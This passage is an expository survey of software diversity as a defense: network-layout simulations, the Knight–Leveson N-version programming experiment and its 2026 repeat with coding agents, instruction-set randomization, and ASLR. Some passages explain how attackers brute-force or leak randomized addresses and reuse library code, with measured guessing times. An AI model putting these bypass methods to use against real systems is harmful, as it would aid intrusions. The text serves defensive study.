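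A defender can also change which machines are linked instead of changing their software. In *Vulnerability-Aware Resilient Networks*, Zhang, Cho and colleagues (2020) simulated a network that cuts links between machines running the same package, or a badly flawed one, and adds links between machines that differ. They assumed that an attacker who has learned to exploit a package always succeeds against it afterward. On three real network layouts, their method limited infections while keeping more of the network connected than graph coloring did. The approach extends a suggestion by one of Schneier's readers to put firewalls between groups of machines. It suits networks of sensors or small devices, where a controller can decide which machines communicate. An office has less freedom to change its links, because staff need to reach particular colleagues whatever software they use.

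### Cutting off machines that escaped infection

Machines that an exploit cannot infect may still lose their connections when infected machines fail. The 43% figure that Geer cited in 2005 comes from a simulation of this problem. In *A Predator Prey Approach to Diversity Based Defenses in Heterogeneous Networks*, Gorman, Kulkarni and colleagues built a scale-free network of 12,000 machines and gave a randomly chosen 1% of them a second, vulnerable kind of software. They simulated an attack that disabled all of those machines and counted the machines that had lost contact with the network. They repeated this at 2%, 3% and so on up to 100%. The number cut off rose steadily until the vulnerable software reached 43% of machines, where it jumped abruptly.

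In a second series, they gave the vulnerable software to the best-connected machines first. The damage then rose much faster, and the break came at around 17%. A product with a modest overall share can therefore be dangerous if it runs the machines everyone else depends on. Routers were the obvious worry, since Cisco reportedly had 86% of that market at the time.

The 43% figure is not a safe basis for a law. Gorman and colleagues warned against treating their results as hard numbers, because they could vary widely with the shape of the network and the type of attack. In January 2004, Gorman told a mailing list of network operators that the first runs had put the break at 23 or 24% because of a flaw in the code. Correcting the flaw reversed the policy conclusion. Gorman wrote that the research could not have supported action against monopolies if the lower figure had been right, because no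 government could hold every vendor below 23%, and even a competitive market would contain products large enough to do heavy damage.

In a reply on the same list, an operator pointed out a benefit the simulation had omitted. If ten products each had 10% of the market and attackers could not tell which one a machine ran, nine attempts in ten would fail, and each failure might set off an intrusion alarm. But he thought such a market was unrealistic, because every difficulty he had met in getting people to switch products had come from vendor lock-in.

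A better network layout can reduce the harm a software flaw does to machines that don't have it, without the need to buy more kinds of software. *Would Diversity Really Increase the Robustness of the Routing Infrastructure* (Caballero, 2017) separates two effects of a flaw in one make of router. The routers of that make fail whatever the layout, but a better layout can keep the other routers connected to each other.

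Newell, Obenshain and colleagues (2015), in *Increasing Network Resiliency by Optimally Assigning Diverse Variants to Routing Nodes*, measured how much the placement of software variants affects a network's resilience. They used the real map of a cloud company's data centers, in which each customer connected to three routing machines, and assumed three variants of the routing software. An attacker had a 10% chance of compromising one variant, 15% for another and 20% for the third, independently of one another. Two customers could communicate if a path of uncompromised machines connected them.

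With the best variant everywhere, an average pair of customers had a 90% chance of staying connected. The best arrangement of the two stronger variants raised this to 98.5%, and adding the third and weakest variant raised it to 99.7%. The weakest variant helped because, in that arrangement, any one of the three could connect all the customers by itself. This made the network an all-must-fail system, in which customers lost contact only if all three variants failed. The chance of that was 0.1 × 0.15 × 0.2, or 0.3%.

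A careless arrangement lost much of this advantage. Newell and colleagues tried 100,000 random assignments of the three variants and got a median of 93.7%. The best of these reached 98.8%, which still left customers disconnected four times as often as the optimal arrangement did. The worst gave 75.1%, below the 80% that the weakest variant would have achieved alone. A path that runs through all three variants breaks if any one of them fails, and a badly mixed network consists largely of such paths. Finding the best arrangement is computationally hard for large networks, but an approximate method reached 99.2% in under half a second.

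This conflicts with O'Donnell and Sethu's advice that neighboring machines should run different software to stop an infection from spreading. Machines with the same software should form unbroken chains across the network to keep messages moving after one variant has failed. A designer has to decide which danger is worse before choosing where each platform goes.

### The quality of the added software

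Adding a weaker variant helped Newell and colleagues' network because the network could work without it. In an ordinary office network, adding weaker software mostly increases the number of compromised computers. In *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Software Diversity*, Chen, Garcia-Lebron and colleagues (2021) simulated attacks on a company network of 2,003 computers: three servers and ten groups of 200 desktops. An attacker got into some machines from outside, tried to take full control of them, and moved on to others. The simulation followed individual applications, library functions and operating-system functions, because an application with no flaws of its own can still be compromised through a flaw in a function it calls.

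In the first test, each computer ran one of two operating systems, chosen at random. One had a 20% chance of containing a flaw and the other a 40% chance. Compared with using the better system everywhere, the mixture raised the average share of compromised applications from about 37% to 45%. Mixing browsers lowered the share from about 41% to 39% when half the machines moved from a browser with a 40% chance of being flawed to one with a 20% chance.

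Next they compared one version of every program with ten independently written versions. If all the versions were equally likely to have a flaw and the attacker could exploit every flaw, using ten versions made almost no difference to the damage on average. Ten versions that each had a 20% chance of a flaw led to 1.5 times as many compromised applications as a single version with a 10% chance. This could easily happen in practice if a company spread one programming budget over ten versions.

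But the average doesn't show the main benefit of variety. In the four-platform example, the average loss is 10% either way. The simulation did show part of that benefit. As the attacker acquired more exploits, damage rose gradually in the diverse network but in sudden jumps in the uniform one, because a single new exploit could compromise a large share of the uniform network's machines.

Chen and colleagues also limited the attacker to two exploits for each program. Adding versions then brought no significant improvement until there were more than ten, and the gains came fastest between 20 and 60. Nobody will pay for ten independent operating systems, but the threshold is that high because the study assumes that only one version in five has a flaw. Ten versions then contain about two flaws, and two exploits cover them. If every version has a flaw, which is closer to the truth for a large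 operating system, then with three versions an attacker with two exploits can reach only two thirds of the machines.

Chen and colleagues also found that using ten versions of the applications, libraries and operating system together cut the share of compromised applications by 39%, but this improvement must have come from better software rather than from diversity. They assumed that the diversified software was half as likely to be flawed and that the attacker had every exploit. They had already found that variety alone changes almost nothing against such an attacker.

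Other defenses had more effect than adding versions in these simulations. In a statistical analysis of 568 simulated cases, the share of flaws that the attacker could exploit had about five times as much influence as the number of versions on how many applications were compromised. Strict limits on what each program could call on its own machine had more than twice as much influence as the number of versions on how many operating systems were compromised. Both comparisons depend on the range of values that Chen and colleagues chose to simulate, but they support GAO's preference for fewer flaws and quicker patches.

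### What correlated failure costs

Much of the cost of an attack comes from how long machines stay out of use, so a company can't estimate that cost from only the average number of compromised machines or the chance of losing all of them. Chen, Kataria and Krishnan modeled this downtime with queueing theory in *On Software Diversification, Correlated Failures and Risk Management*. When machines share a flaw, they fail together, and a repair crew that could easily handle a few failures at a time has a long line of machines to fix.

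The four-platform example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the organization has 100 machines and its staff can restore ten a day. If all 100 fail at once, ten come back after one day, ten after two, and the last ten after ten, so the organization loses 550 machine-days of work. With a 10% chance of such a failure, the expected loss is 55 machine-days. If only one of the four platforms fails, taking down 25 machines, the loss is 45 machine-days. The expected loss across all combinations of platform failures is about 22 machine-days, assuming that nothing spreads between platforms. The expected number of failed machines is ten in both cases, but the mixed organization loses less than half as much work on average.

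Staff who have to know four platforms may work more slowly. If they restored only five machines a day, the expected loss would be about 37 machine-days, still below 55. The organization must weigh this reduction against the cost of buying and running four platforms, the trouble of exchanging files between them, and more frequent incidents, since the chance that something goes wrong rises from 10% to 34%.

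Chen, Kataria and Krishnan weighed three kinds of spending: on security products that prevent attacks, on diversification that limits how many machines fail together, and on staff who repair them. The best mix depends on the company's circumstances, and diversification is worthwhile only in some of them. They concluded that a company will buy too much of the same software if it counts the benefits of compatibility but ignores the downtime when machines fail together. Such a company misjudges its own losses, whereas Geer's point was about infected machines disrupting strangers. Better accounting could correct the company's mistake, but it would not make a company pay for harm to others.

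Some recent proposals try to reward diversity or reduce the work it takes. *Proving and Rewarding Client Diversity to Strengthen Resilience of Blockchain Networks* (2024) concerns networks whose participants must follow the same rules but can run different programs to do so. A bug in one program then affects only the participants who run it, and the paper proposes rewarding participants for proven diversity. *Hard Shell, Reliable Core* (2025) deals with services that run several copies of a program to keep working if some copies fail. Its design, ShellFT, splits each copy into smaller parts so that engineers can diversify the critical parts without writing a different version of the whole program.

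## Do separately built programs fail separately?

The 1 in 10,000 chance of losing all four platforms rests on the assumption that a flaw in one has nothing to do with flaws in the others. Software reliability researchers tested that assumption in the 1980s, before the dispute over Microsoft, because engineers wanted to rely on it in aircraft and nuclear plants.

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs every version on each input and takes a vote on the outputs. Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed it in the late 1970s as the software counterpart of spare hardware. If three versions each fail on a share *p* of inputs, and fail independently, then a majority of them fails on a share

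*3p² − 2p³*

If *p* is 1 in 1,000, that comes to about 3 in a million. With such figures in mind, some supporters argued that each version didn't need to be as reliable as a program running alone, and one suggestion was to buy versions by mail order from hobbyists. But people who never meet may still make mistakes on the same hard part of a problem.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports an experiment designed to test directly whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a version of the same program in Pascal. The program read up to 100 radar points and determined whether to launch an interceptor against a missile, based on fifteen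 conditions. Most were geometric, such as whether a set of points fitted inside a circle of a given radius. An earlier project had used the same specification and exposed its ambiguities, which Knight and Leveson removed.

The students were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, which differed between programs so that the screening would not remove the same mistake from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on one million random inputs and compared the 241 yes-or-no results for each input with those of a trusted 28th program. A single wrong result counted as a failure. They estimated that the million inputs represented about twenty years of unusual radar events.

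The 27 programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests, and the worst was right on 99%. Yet two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. At least three failed on 704 of those tests, and eight failed on two of them.

To see how many joint failures chance would produce, let *p₁*, *p₂* and so on be the versions' individual failure rates. If failures are independent, the chance that no version fails on a given test is

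*P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₂₇)*

A similar sum gives *P₁*, the chance that exactly one program fails, and the chance that two or more fail is 1 − *P₀* − *P₁*. Multiplying this by a million tests gives about 127 joint failures if the programs fail independently, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?*. The actual number was ten times that. Knight and Leveson calculated that it was 100 standard deviations above the prediction, when 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

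They found 45 faults in the programs, and about half involved two or more versions. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles. The two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic but can differ in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and other students checked for only one of these cases. This mistake made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and whenever the second failed, so did the first.

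The common faults appeared at both universities, so a shared education does not explain the overlap. One of the most experienced programmers, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, made several of the same mistakes as other students. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this one problem and did not claim that N-version programming was useless. They advised against using it where lives were at stake until there was more evidence.

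### The critics and the reply

Avizienis and three of his former students at UCLA criticized the experiment for years. Knight and Leveson eventually answered them point by point in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Avizienis blamed the result on a "casual programming process" and on classroom programmers, and conjectured that a rigorous method would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs were more reliable than any for which the UCLA group had published failure rates. The critics also thought that 200 acceptance tests were far too few. Knight and Leveson answered that the students had tested their own programs before that stage. A separate study by Shimeall and Leveson had found that extensive testing was unlikely to catch the faults behind joint failures. People who design tests may overlook the same cases as people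 who write programs.

The UCLA group also claimed to have obtained different results. In a later experiment with six versions of a flight-control program, it had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance. But different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, and nobody at UCLA had tested whether that happened more often than chance would predict. A NASA-led team that included one of the critics did run such a test, on twenty programs written at four universities, and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

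Critics also objected that the six-page specification left little room for variety, compared with UCLA's 64 pages. Knight and Leveson answered that UCLA's was longer because it told programmers how to do the job, down to the algorithms and data structures, which made their programs more alike.

The critics had a stronger argument about what counts as a failure. One of them, Mark Joseph, argued that a voting system gives a wrong answer only if most versions make the same error, whereas Knight and Leveson counted any test on which most versions failed, even if their errors differed. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that produces no answer has also failed. That is true of an aircraft's main flight controls, but some systems can stop safely. In their 1986 paper, they describe a Swedish railway system that ran two programs and turned the signals red if they disagreed. Two versions that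 fail in different ways are still useful in such a system.

Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, later objected that the launch problem itself could make unrelated mistakes show up together. It contains many steps that combine conditions with "or", so the result is true if any one of them is true. Suppose a program wrongly marks one condition as true. The mistake shows only when all the other conditions are false, because otherwise the result would have been true anyway. Two programs with unrelated mistakes of this kind will therefore fail on the same inputs. If the correct result is "false" on 1% of inputs, joint failures will be 100 times as common as they would be if the programs failed independently. Bishop concluded that the launch program might be close to a worst case for this effect. But the effect had little room to occur in the NASA program, and its versions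 still failed together, largely because programmers had misunderstood the specification or the problem.

### Why some inputs are harder than others

In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985), the NASA researchers Eckhardt and Lee had already explained why independence was unlikely. Their model starts from an imaginary population of all the programs that qualified people might write to one specification. For each input, *θ* is the share of those programs that fail on it. *θ* is near 0 for an easy input and 0.5 for an input that confuses half of all programmers.

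A program picked at random fails on a random input with probability E[*θ*], the average of *θ* over all inputs. Now pick two programs separately. On any one input they fail together with probability *θ*², since the choice of the first does not affect the choice of the second. Averaged over all inputs, the chance of a joint failure is

*E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)*

Here Var(*θ*), the variance, measures how much difficulty varies between inputs. The first term is what independence would predict, and the second is the excess. Because a variance cannot be negative, separately written programs fail together more often than independence predicts unless every input is equally hard.

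Suppose 1% of inputs have a *θ* of 0.5 and the rest have a *θ* of 0. A single program then fails on 0.5% of inputs. If two programs failed independently, their joint failure rate would be 0.005², or 0.000025. The actual rate is 0.01 × 0.5², or 0.0025, which is a hundred times higher.

A vote among three versions does not help in this example, because the majority is wrong half the time on each hard input, as often as a single version. Adding more versions does not change that. If *θ* were above 0.5 on some inputs, larger votes would do worse on them. If the same average failure rate were spread over more inputs, with a *θ* of 0.1 on 5% of them, a three-version vote would fail on 0.14% of inputs instead of 0.5%. Because the average failure rate is the same in both cases, a designer cannot use it to work out how much voting will help.

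Eckhardt and Lee illustrated their model with a distribution they thought plausible, because nobody had yet measured one. In it, a single version fails twice in 10,000 runs. To get below one failure in a billion, a system would need five versions if failures were independent but seventeen under their model.

### Making the hard inputs differ

If separate teams working in the same way tend to find the same inputs hard, a project can require them to work in different ways. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* calls this forced diversity, in contrast to the case where teams have a free hand. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to cover it. If programs made by method A fail with probability *θ_A* on a given input and those made by method B with probability *θ_B*, the joint failure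 rate becomes

*E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)*

The covariance is positive if the two methods tend to have trouble with the same inputs. Unlike a variance, it can also be negative, in which case the programs fail together less often than independent ones would. Suppose each method has a *θ* of 0.5 on 1% of inputs, as before. If the two sets of inputs don't overlap, the two programs never fail together.

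But an overlap of just one part in a hundred between the two sets of hard inputs raises the joint failure rate to 0.000025, the same as for independent programs, and any larger overlap raises it further. A designer usually cannot know the overlap in advance. In the experiments that Bishop reviewed, using different programming languages, an obvious way to force variety, made little difference to how many faults the versions shared.

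In a follow-up to a European project on nuclear reactor protection, researchers switched individual faults on and off in three versions of a program and measured how often each pair of faults caused failures together. Some pairs did so far less often than chance would produce. In those pairs, one fault always turned a 0 into a 1 and the other always turned a 1 into a 0, so the two programs were never wrong together. Other pairs coincided far more often than chance, mostly because of gaps in the specification.

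### What voting is still worth

Dependent failures reduce the benefit of voting without removing it. In *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000) used the 1986 data to calculate that an average version failed about 700 times in a million tests, while an average three-version vote failed about 37 times, a nineteenfold improvement. If the versions had failed independently at the same individual rates, a vote would have failed about once in a million tests.

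In the NASA data, the gain ranged from about 2 to 64 times, depending on which sensor failures the testers simulated. It was smallest when the individual versions were most reliable. Littlewood and colleagues concluded that nobody could predict whether three ordinary versions would be a better buy than one excellent version for a given project, since the dependence between versions may rise or fall as the versions improve. Some engineers had argued that the three ordinary versions would always be the better buy.

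The uncertainty is most serious where the requirements are strictest. For critical aircraft systems, regulators look for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) showed that testing one copy of a system to a comparable standard would take over a million years. Engineers could avoid such a long test if they knew that separately built versions failed independently. If three versions run once a second and each fails once in a million runs, independence implies a system failure rate of about 1 in 100 million per hour. Without independence, the rate could be as high as about 1 in 100 per hour. To rule out the higher rates, engineers would have to measure how often pairs of versions fail together, which happens so rarely that measuring it takes as much testing as the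 system itself would.

Airbus used separately written software in its A320, A330 and A340 aircraft, although their safety certification did not depend on it. Boeing decided against it for the 777 because using it would have required restricting communication between software and system engineers, who catch errors in the requirements by talking to one another. In *Modelling software design diversity* (2001), Littlewood, Popov and Strigini wrote that they knew of no catastrophic failure traced to software design in systems with separately written versions. They considered this weak evidence for the approach, since the individual versions may have been good enough on their own.

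### Flaws that an attacker can look for

All of these experiments used random inputs, but an attacker chooses inputs deliberately. Eight versions of the launch program failed together on two tests in a million, which hardly matters if inputs are random. But an attacker would need to find only one such input to defeat all eight. So when defending against an attacker, whether a shared flaw exists matters more than how often it shows up in normal use.

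In *Analysis of operating system diversity for intrusion tolerance* (2014), Garcia, Bessani and colleagues asked whether a service could survive a break-in by running copies on different operating systems. They used eighteen years of records from the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's public catalog of software flaws, to compare eleven systems from the Windows, Linux, BSD and Solaris families. For each of the 55 possible pairs, they counted the vulnerabilities that affected both systems.

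Several combinations of systems shared few flaws. Systems from the same family shared many more, as one would expect, because they inherit code from a common ancestor. The overlap also shrank when the researchers left out flaws in bundled applications and flaws that an attacker could exploit only from the machine itself. A company that wants different systems should therefore choose them from different families and install as little of the same software on them as possible.

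These counts include only flaws that somebody found and reported, and they may miss some of the overlap because a catalog entry may not name every affected product. But even when two systems share a flaw, an attacker may need a different exploit for each, as the Morris worm did for VAX and Sun machines.

Even a complete count would leave out the danger that one attacker may hold a separate exploit for each system. Eckhardt and Lee's reasoning applies here too, with attackers in place of inputs. In the four-platform example, every attacker had a 10% chance of an exploit for each platform. If instead one attacker in ten is a well-funded agency with a 70% chance for each platform, and the rest have about a 3% chance, the average is still 10%. But the chance that a randomly chosen attacker can break all four rises from 0.01% to 2.4%, even if the platforms have no flaw in common.

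### Versions written by language models

N-version programming stayed rare because paying several teams was expensive. Language models, AI systems that can write programs from a description in ordinary English, have made extra versions cheap.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the 1986 experiment with AI systems that write, run and correct code on their own. They gave the original specification to 23 models from several companies and asked each for three versions, one each in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then tested on a million random inputs.

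| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Versions tested | 27 | 48 |
| Versions that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures per version | about 700 | 387 |
| Tests on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected under independence | about 127 | about 115 |
| Average failures of a three-version vote | about 37 | 131 |

The agents' programs were better on average than the students', but voting helped them much less. It cut the agents' failures by a factor of three, compared with nineteen for the students in 1986. The factor of three overstates the usual benefit, because one version with 10,469 failures accounted for more than half of the agents' total. Without that version, the average program failed about 173 times, not much more than the 131 failures of the average vote.

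Voting did little because many versions contained the same mistake. Two of the fifteen conditions require the smallest circle that encloses three points. Many programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is too large when the points form a triangle with an obtuse angle. Using different programming languages did not prevent this. Of the 146 pairs of programs written in different languages where both programs failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. Comparing angles with rounded numbers also caused errors again, forty years after it had caused them in four of the students' programs.

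One specification is little evidence for a general conclusion. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 programming-contest problems, using five languages and three styles of instruction. They discarded programs that failed basic tests, then measured how often a vote among the rest passed every test for a problem. A single program passed every test 88% of the time, a vote among three programs 90%, and a vote among five 91%. These gains were less than half of what they would have been if the programs had failed independently.

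Nogueira and colleagues also compared ways of making the versions differ. Three programs from the same model achieved 27% of the possible improvement, and three from a mixture of models achieved 44%. Mixing languages helped less, raising the share from 37% to 44%, and varying the instructions made almost no difference. The failures overlapped most on extreme inputs, such as the largest values a problem allowed. Programs that seemed to fail in different ways often had the same fault. On one problem, 34 faulty programs showed 16 different patterns of failure, but most came from the same mistake of relying on overall totals when the answer depended on where values lay in a grid.

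The study's twelve models did not include the largest available in 2026. The stronger models among them overlapped less with others, so a mixture of better models might do better. But voting is also less necessary when the models are stronger. The most reliable combination of two models got 97% of problems right, while the better of the two got 98% on its own. Nogueira and colleagues therefore advise anyone considering a mixture to test the best single model first.

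## Can copies of one program be made different automatically?

Separately written programs often fail together because their programmers make the same mistakes. Artificial diversity leaves the mistakes in place but varies details that exploits depend on, such as where data sits in memory, so an exploit that works on one copy should fail on another. It also allows many more variants. *Randomized Instruction Set Emulation to Disrupt Binary Code Injection Attacks* (Barrantes, Ackley and colleagues, 2003) puts the usual number of separately written versions at around ten, whereas an automatic tool could make every copy of a program different.

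### What can vary

In *Operating System Protection Through Program Evolution*, Cohen (1993) proposed generating equivalent programs automatically. He counted two programs as equivalent if they produce the same sequence of outputs from the same sequence of inputs, even if they differ in speed and size. A tool could replace instructions with others that have the same effect, reorder them, or insert code that does nothing. Cohen thought attacks succeed largely because defenses stay the same while attacks change.

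*Building Diverse Computer Systems* (Forrest, Somayaji and Ackley, 1997) proposed making copies of a program differ by randomizing everything that the programming language leaves arbitrary. A language defines what a program must do but leaves much else open. For example, C does not specify how far apart a function's variables must lie in memory. Compilers, which translate programs into machine instructions, usually settle such details the same way every time, and exploits rely on that consistency.

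| Detail | What differs between copies | What an attacker can no longer assume |
|---|---|---|
| Memory layout | Where code, libraries and data sit | The address to send the processor to |
| Data layout | The order and spacing of variables | The distance from an input to the return address |
| Code order | The choice and order of instructions | Where a useful piece of code lies |
| Instruction encoding | The numbers that stand for each instruction | That the processor will understand injected code |

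They tested the second of these with a modified version of gcc, a widely used free compiler. The stack is the memory that holds a function's variables and return address. Whenever a function asked for more than 16 bytes of it, the compiler added 8 to 64 extra bytes, in multiples of eight. They then ran a known exploit against lpr, a Linux printing program. The exploit needed an overlong input to reach the return address, and the padding prevented that. Two programs compiled this way ran at almost the same speed as before but used roughly 10 to 15% more stack.

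A test against one exploit is weak evidence, and eight possible amounts of padding are few. Barrantes and colleagues later noted that exploit writers already handled small differences between versions by including several copies of the false return address. The padding also left another copy of the attacker's input at a predictable location in memory. Forrest and colleagues planned to randomize that location next.

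They also admitted that some programs depend by accident on a particular layout and can fail when it is varied. Nor does this kind of variation help against a flaw in what a program is designed to do. For example, the debugging option that let the Morris worm in through sendmail would have worked on every randomized copy.

### Scrambled instructions

The Morris worm also sent machine instructions inside a request and got the processor to run them. Instruction-set randomization makes such injected code meaningless. Barrantes, Forrest and their colleagues built a version called RISE. As a program loads, RISE generates a secret sequence of random bytes as long as the program's code and combines each byte of code with one of them. Just before an instruction runs, RISE reverses the operation, which restores the program's own code. An intruder's code that arrives over the network was never combined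 with the secret bytes, so the reversal turns it into gibberish.

To get around this, an attacker must know or guess the secret bytes for the place where the injected code will land. Each secret byte has 256 possible values, so every additional byte of code multiplies the number of possibilities by 256. Most attack code is at least dozens of bytes long.

RISE stopped all 14 attacks in the main test, twelve of them real and two artificial. But ordinary processors have a fixed instruction set, so RISE ran programs inside an emulator, a software imitation of a processor. Nine of the attacks failed in the emulator even without scrambling, so only the other five tested whether scrambling works. In a separate test, Barrantes and colleagues scrambled a piece of attack code in 30,000 different ways and ran each result. The attacker never gained control of the program, which crashed in 99.8% of cases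 and appeared to loop forever in the rest.

The emulator was already very slow, and scrambling slowed programs by a further 5% or so. The secret bytes and the private copies of shared libraries each took up about as much memory as the code they protected.

Mainstream operating systems adopted a simpler defense against injected code. They mark each area of memory as writable or executable, but not both, so the processor does not run anything that arrived as data. *SoK*, a 2014 survey by Larsen, Homescu and colleagues, reported that this stopped most code injection with negligible slowdown. Attackers responded by reusing code already in memory. For instance, they could redirect a program to a function in its standard library that runs commands. Neither scrambling nor the ban on executing data prevents this, because the code is legitimate.

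### Random addresses

An attacker who wants to reuse code has to know where it is in memory. Address-space layout randomization (ASLR) hides the location. When a program starts, the operating system randomly shifts the main regions of its memory: the program's code, its libraries, the stack, and the heap, from which the program takes extra memory as it runs. The system gives the program the correct addresses as it loads, so the program works normally. But an exploit with an old address built in sends the processor to the wrong place and usually causes a crash.

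The anonymous developer of PaX, a set of security patches for Linux, coined the name address space layout randomization (ASLR) in July 2001 and released the first parts of an implementation the next month. OpenBSD, a free Unix system known for its attention to security, added an optional random shift of the stack in August 2001 and random library addresses in version 3.4, released in November 2003. OpenBSD describes that version as the first widely used system with ASLR on by default. Standard Linux followed in 2005, Windows Vista in 2006 and FreeBSD only in 2023. Several of these dates, including PaX's, come from isopenbsdsecu.re's *ASLR*, a history by a critic of OpenBSD.

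New platforms can still lack memory layout randomization. The OSv system packages one program with just enough operating system to run it in the cloud. Its copies had nearly identical memory layouts until Wollman and Hastings (2026) added randomization, as described in *Hardening the OSv Unikernel with Efficient Address Randomization*.

ASLR spread because it barely slows programs down. The main work is preparing programs, since a program's own code can move only if the compiler has made it position-independent. OpenBSD had the necessary support in 2008 but did not turn it on for all programs until 2012. Attackers can take advantage of code that stays at a fixed address. In a test in *HAVE* (2026), a stack-overflow exploit always worked against an unprotected program. It worked 20% of the time when the program had some protections but kept its code at a fixed address, and never in 100 trials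 when the code moved as well.

### How many guesses it takes

Engineers measure the uncertainty that randomization creates as entropy, in bits. With *N* random bits there are 2ᴺ equally likely positions. If the layout stays fixed, an attacker can try the positions in turn, and the right one is equally likely to come up at any point in the search. The average number of guesses is therefore

*(2ᴺ + 1)/2 ≈ 2ᴺ⁻¹*

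For 16 bits, that is about 32,768. If every guess meets a new layout, the average doubles to 65,536.

Randomization hinders a worm that tries each machine only once far more than an intruder who can keep trying. Slammer sent one packet to an internet address and moved on. If 16 random bits had hidden the memory address it relied on, only one in 65,536 of the packets that reached a vulnerable machine would have taken it over. An infected machine would have needed more than ten days, instead of 14 seconds, to infect another. Most of the other packets would have crashed the database program they hit.

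Web servers give an attacker more chances to guess, because they commonly replace a crashed process at once. In *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization* (2004), Shacham, Page and colleagues attacked the Apache web server on a 32-bit Linux machine protected by PaX. Each memory address had 32 binary digits. Twelve gave the position within a page (the block in which the system hands out memory) and could not vary. PaX kept four more fixed to leave room for large blocks, so only 16 could be randomized. Each wrong guess crashed one of Apache's processes, and the server started another with the same layout.

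In ten trials, the attack took an average of 216 seconds to gain control, with a range of 29 to 810 seconds. Shacham and colleagues concluded that on 32-bit machines this kind of randomization would do little more than slow worms slightly. That conclusion holds for a worm that keeps attacking one target until it gets in, but not for one that works as Slammer did.

That October, Brad Spengler, who developed the grsecurity security patches for Linux, objected on a mailing list that the conditions were unrealistically favorable to the attackers. The two computers shared a local network, where connections open perhaps a hundred times faster than over the Internet. The server accepted 150 connections at once. And because of a peculiarity of Apache, the attackers didn't have to guess another 24 bits, the location of their data on the stack.

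The first objection makes little difference to the conclusion, because even an attack a hundred times slower would have taken only six hours. The 150-connection setting was Apache's default, though Spengler was right that other server programs behave differently. The 24 bits matter more, because at the speed of the test, finding them separately would have added about 15 hours, and finding them together with the other 16 would have taken more than a century.

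Spengler also complained that a competent administrator would notice thousands of crashes. Shacham and colleagues had argued that if a monitor reacted only to ten crashes a minute, an attacker could cause nine a minute and finish the search in two and a half days. They also thought attackers could spread their guesses over many hijacked computers, so blocking one source would not stop them. Spengler replied that fewer than five crashes over a long period would be enough to alert an administrator, and that a record of a failed attempt could reveal the secret flaw the attacker was exploiting.

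Since 2002, grsecurity had also been able to slow the guessing. According to isopenbsdsecu.re's *Missing mitigations*, grsecurity made a server wait 30 seconds before replacing a process after a suspicious crash. At that rate, 32,768 guesses take more than eleven days. The delay may also make real visitors wait.

### What 64-bit systems changed

Shacham and colleagues saw the move to 64-bit computers as the most promising remedy. They expected at least 40 random bits, too many to guess over a network without being noticed. Twenty years later, in *The Illusion of Randomness*, Binosi, Barzasi and colleagues (2024) measured how many random bits three desktop systems provided. On common Intel machines the theoretical limit was 35, because a program could use only 47 bits of an address and 12 of those gave the position within a page. The researchers recorded millions of memory layouts and restarted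 a Mac 5,500 times to measure the real figures.

The table compares their results with the 32-bit system of 2004. The times assume 300 guesses a second, the rate they considered realistic, and a layout that stays fixed during the search.

| System | What moves | Random bits | Average time to guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Linux with PaX, 2004 | Libraries | 16 | 2 minutes |
| Ubuntu Linux 22.04 | Program code | 28.8 | 9 days |
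| Ubuntu Linux 22.04, newer kernel | Libraries over 2 MB | 19.0 | 15 minutes |
| Windows 11 | Libraries | 19.0 | 15 minutes |
| Windows 11 | Program code | 17.0 | 4 minutes |
| macOS 13.4 on Apple's M1 chip | Libraries | 15.6 | 80 seconds |
| macOS 13.4 on Apple's M1 chip | Program code | 11.6 | 5 seconds |

By this measure, macOS protected program code less well than PaX protected libraries on a 32-bit machine in 2004. Windows and macOS also chose library positions only when the computer started. Someone who can already run a program on such a machine doesn't need to guess the libraries' addresses, because they are the same in every program until the next restart.

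Linux did best, but its protection had recently weakened. From version 5.18, the Linux kernel placed large libraries at addresses that were multiples of two megabytes to improve performance. This left nine fewer random bits in their addresses, making them several hundred times easier to guess. The affected libraries included the standard C library, whose functions attackers most often reuse.

Binosi and colleagues tested the weaker protection with a known flaw in an old version of sudo, a program that lets Linux users run commands with administrator rights. The attacker already had an ordinary account on the machine, and the layout changed with every attempt. The expected average for 19 bits was 524,288 attempts. Over 500 runs, the attack took 555,765 attempts on average, or about 33 minutes. With eight attempts in parallel, the average time fell to about four minutes. Binosi and colleagues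 recommended at least 24 bits for program code and libraries, and considered 30 or more good.

### When an address leaks

If the program reveals an address, an attacker doesn't have to guess. ASLR moves each library as one block, and the distances inside the block are the same on every machine with the same version. Suppose a function lies 5,000 bytes from the start of its library, and an attacker learns that it is at address 905,000. The library must start at 900,000, and the attacker can add the known distance of any other function to that number to get its address.

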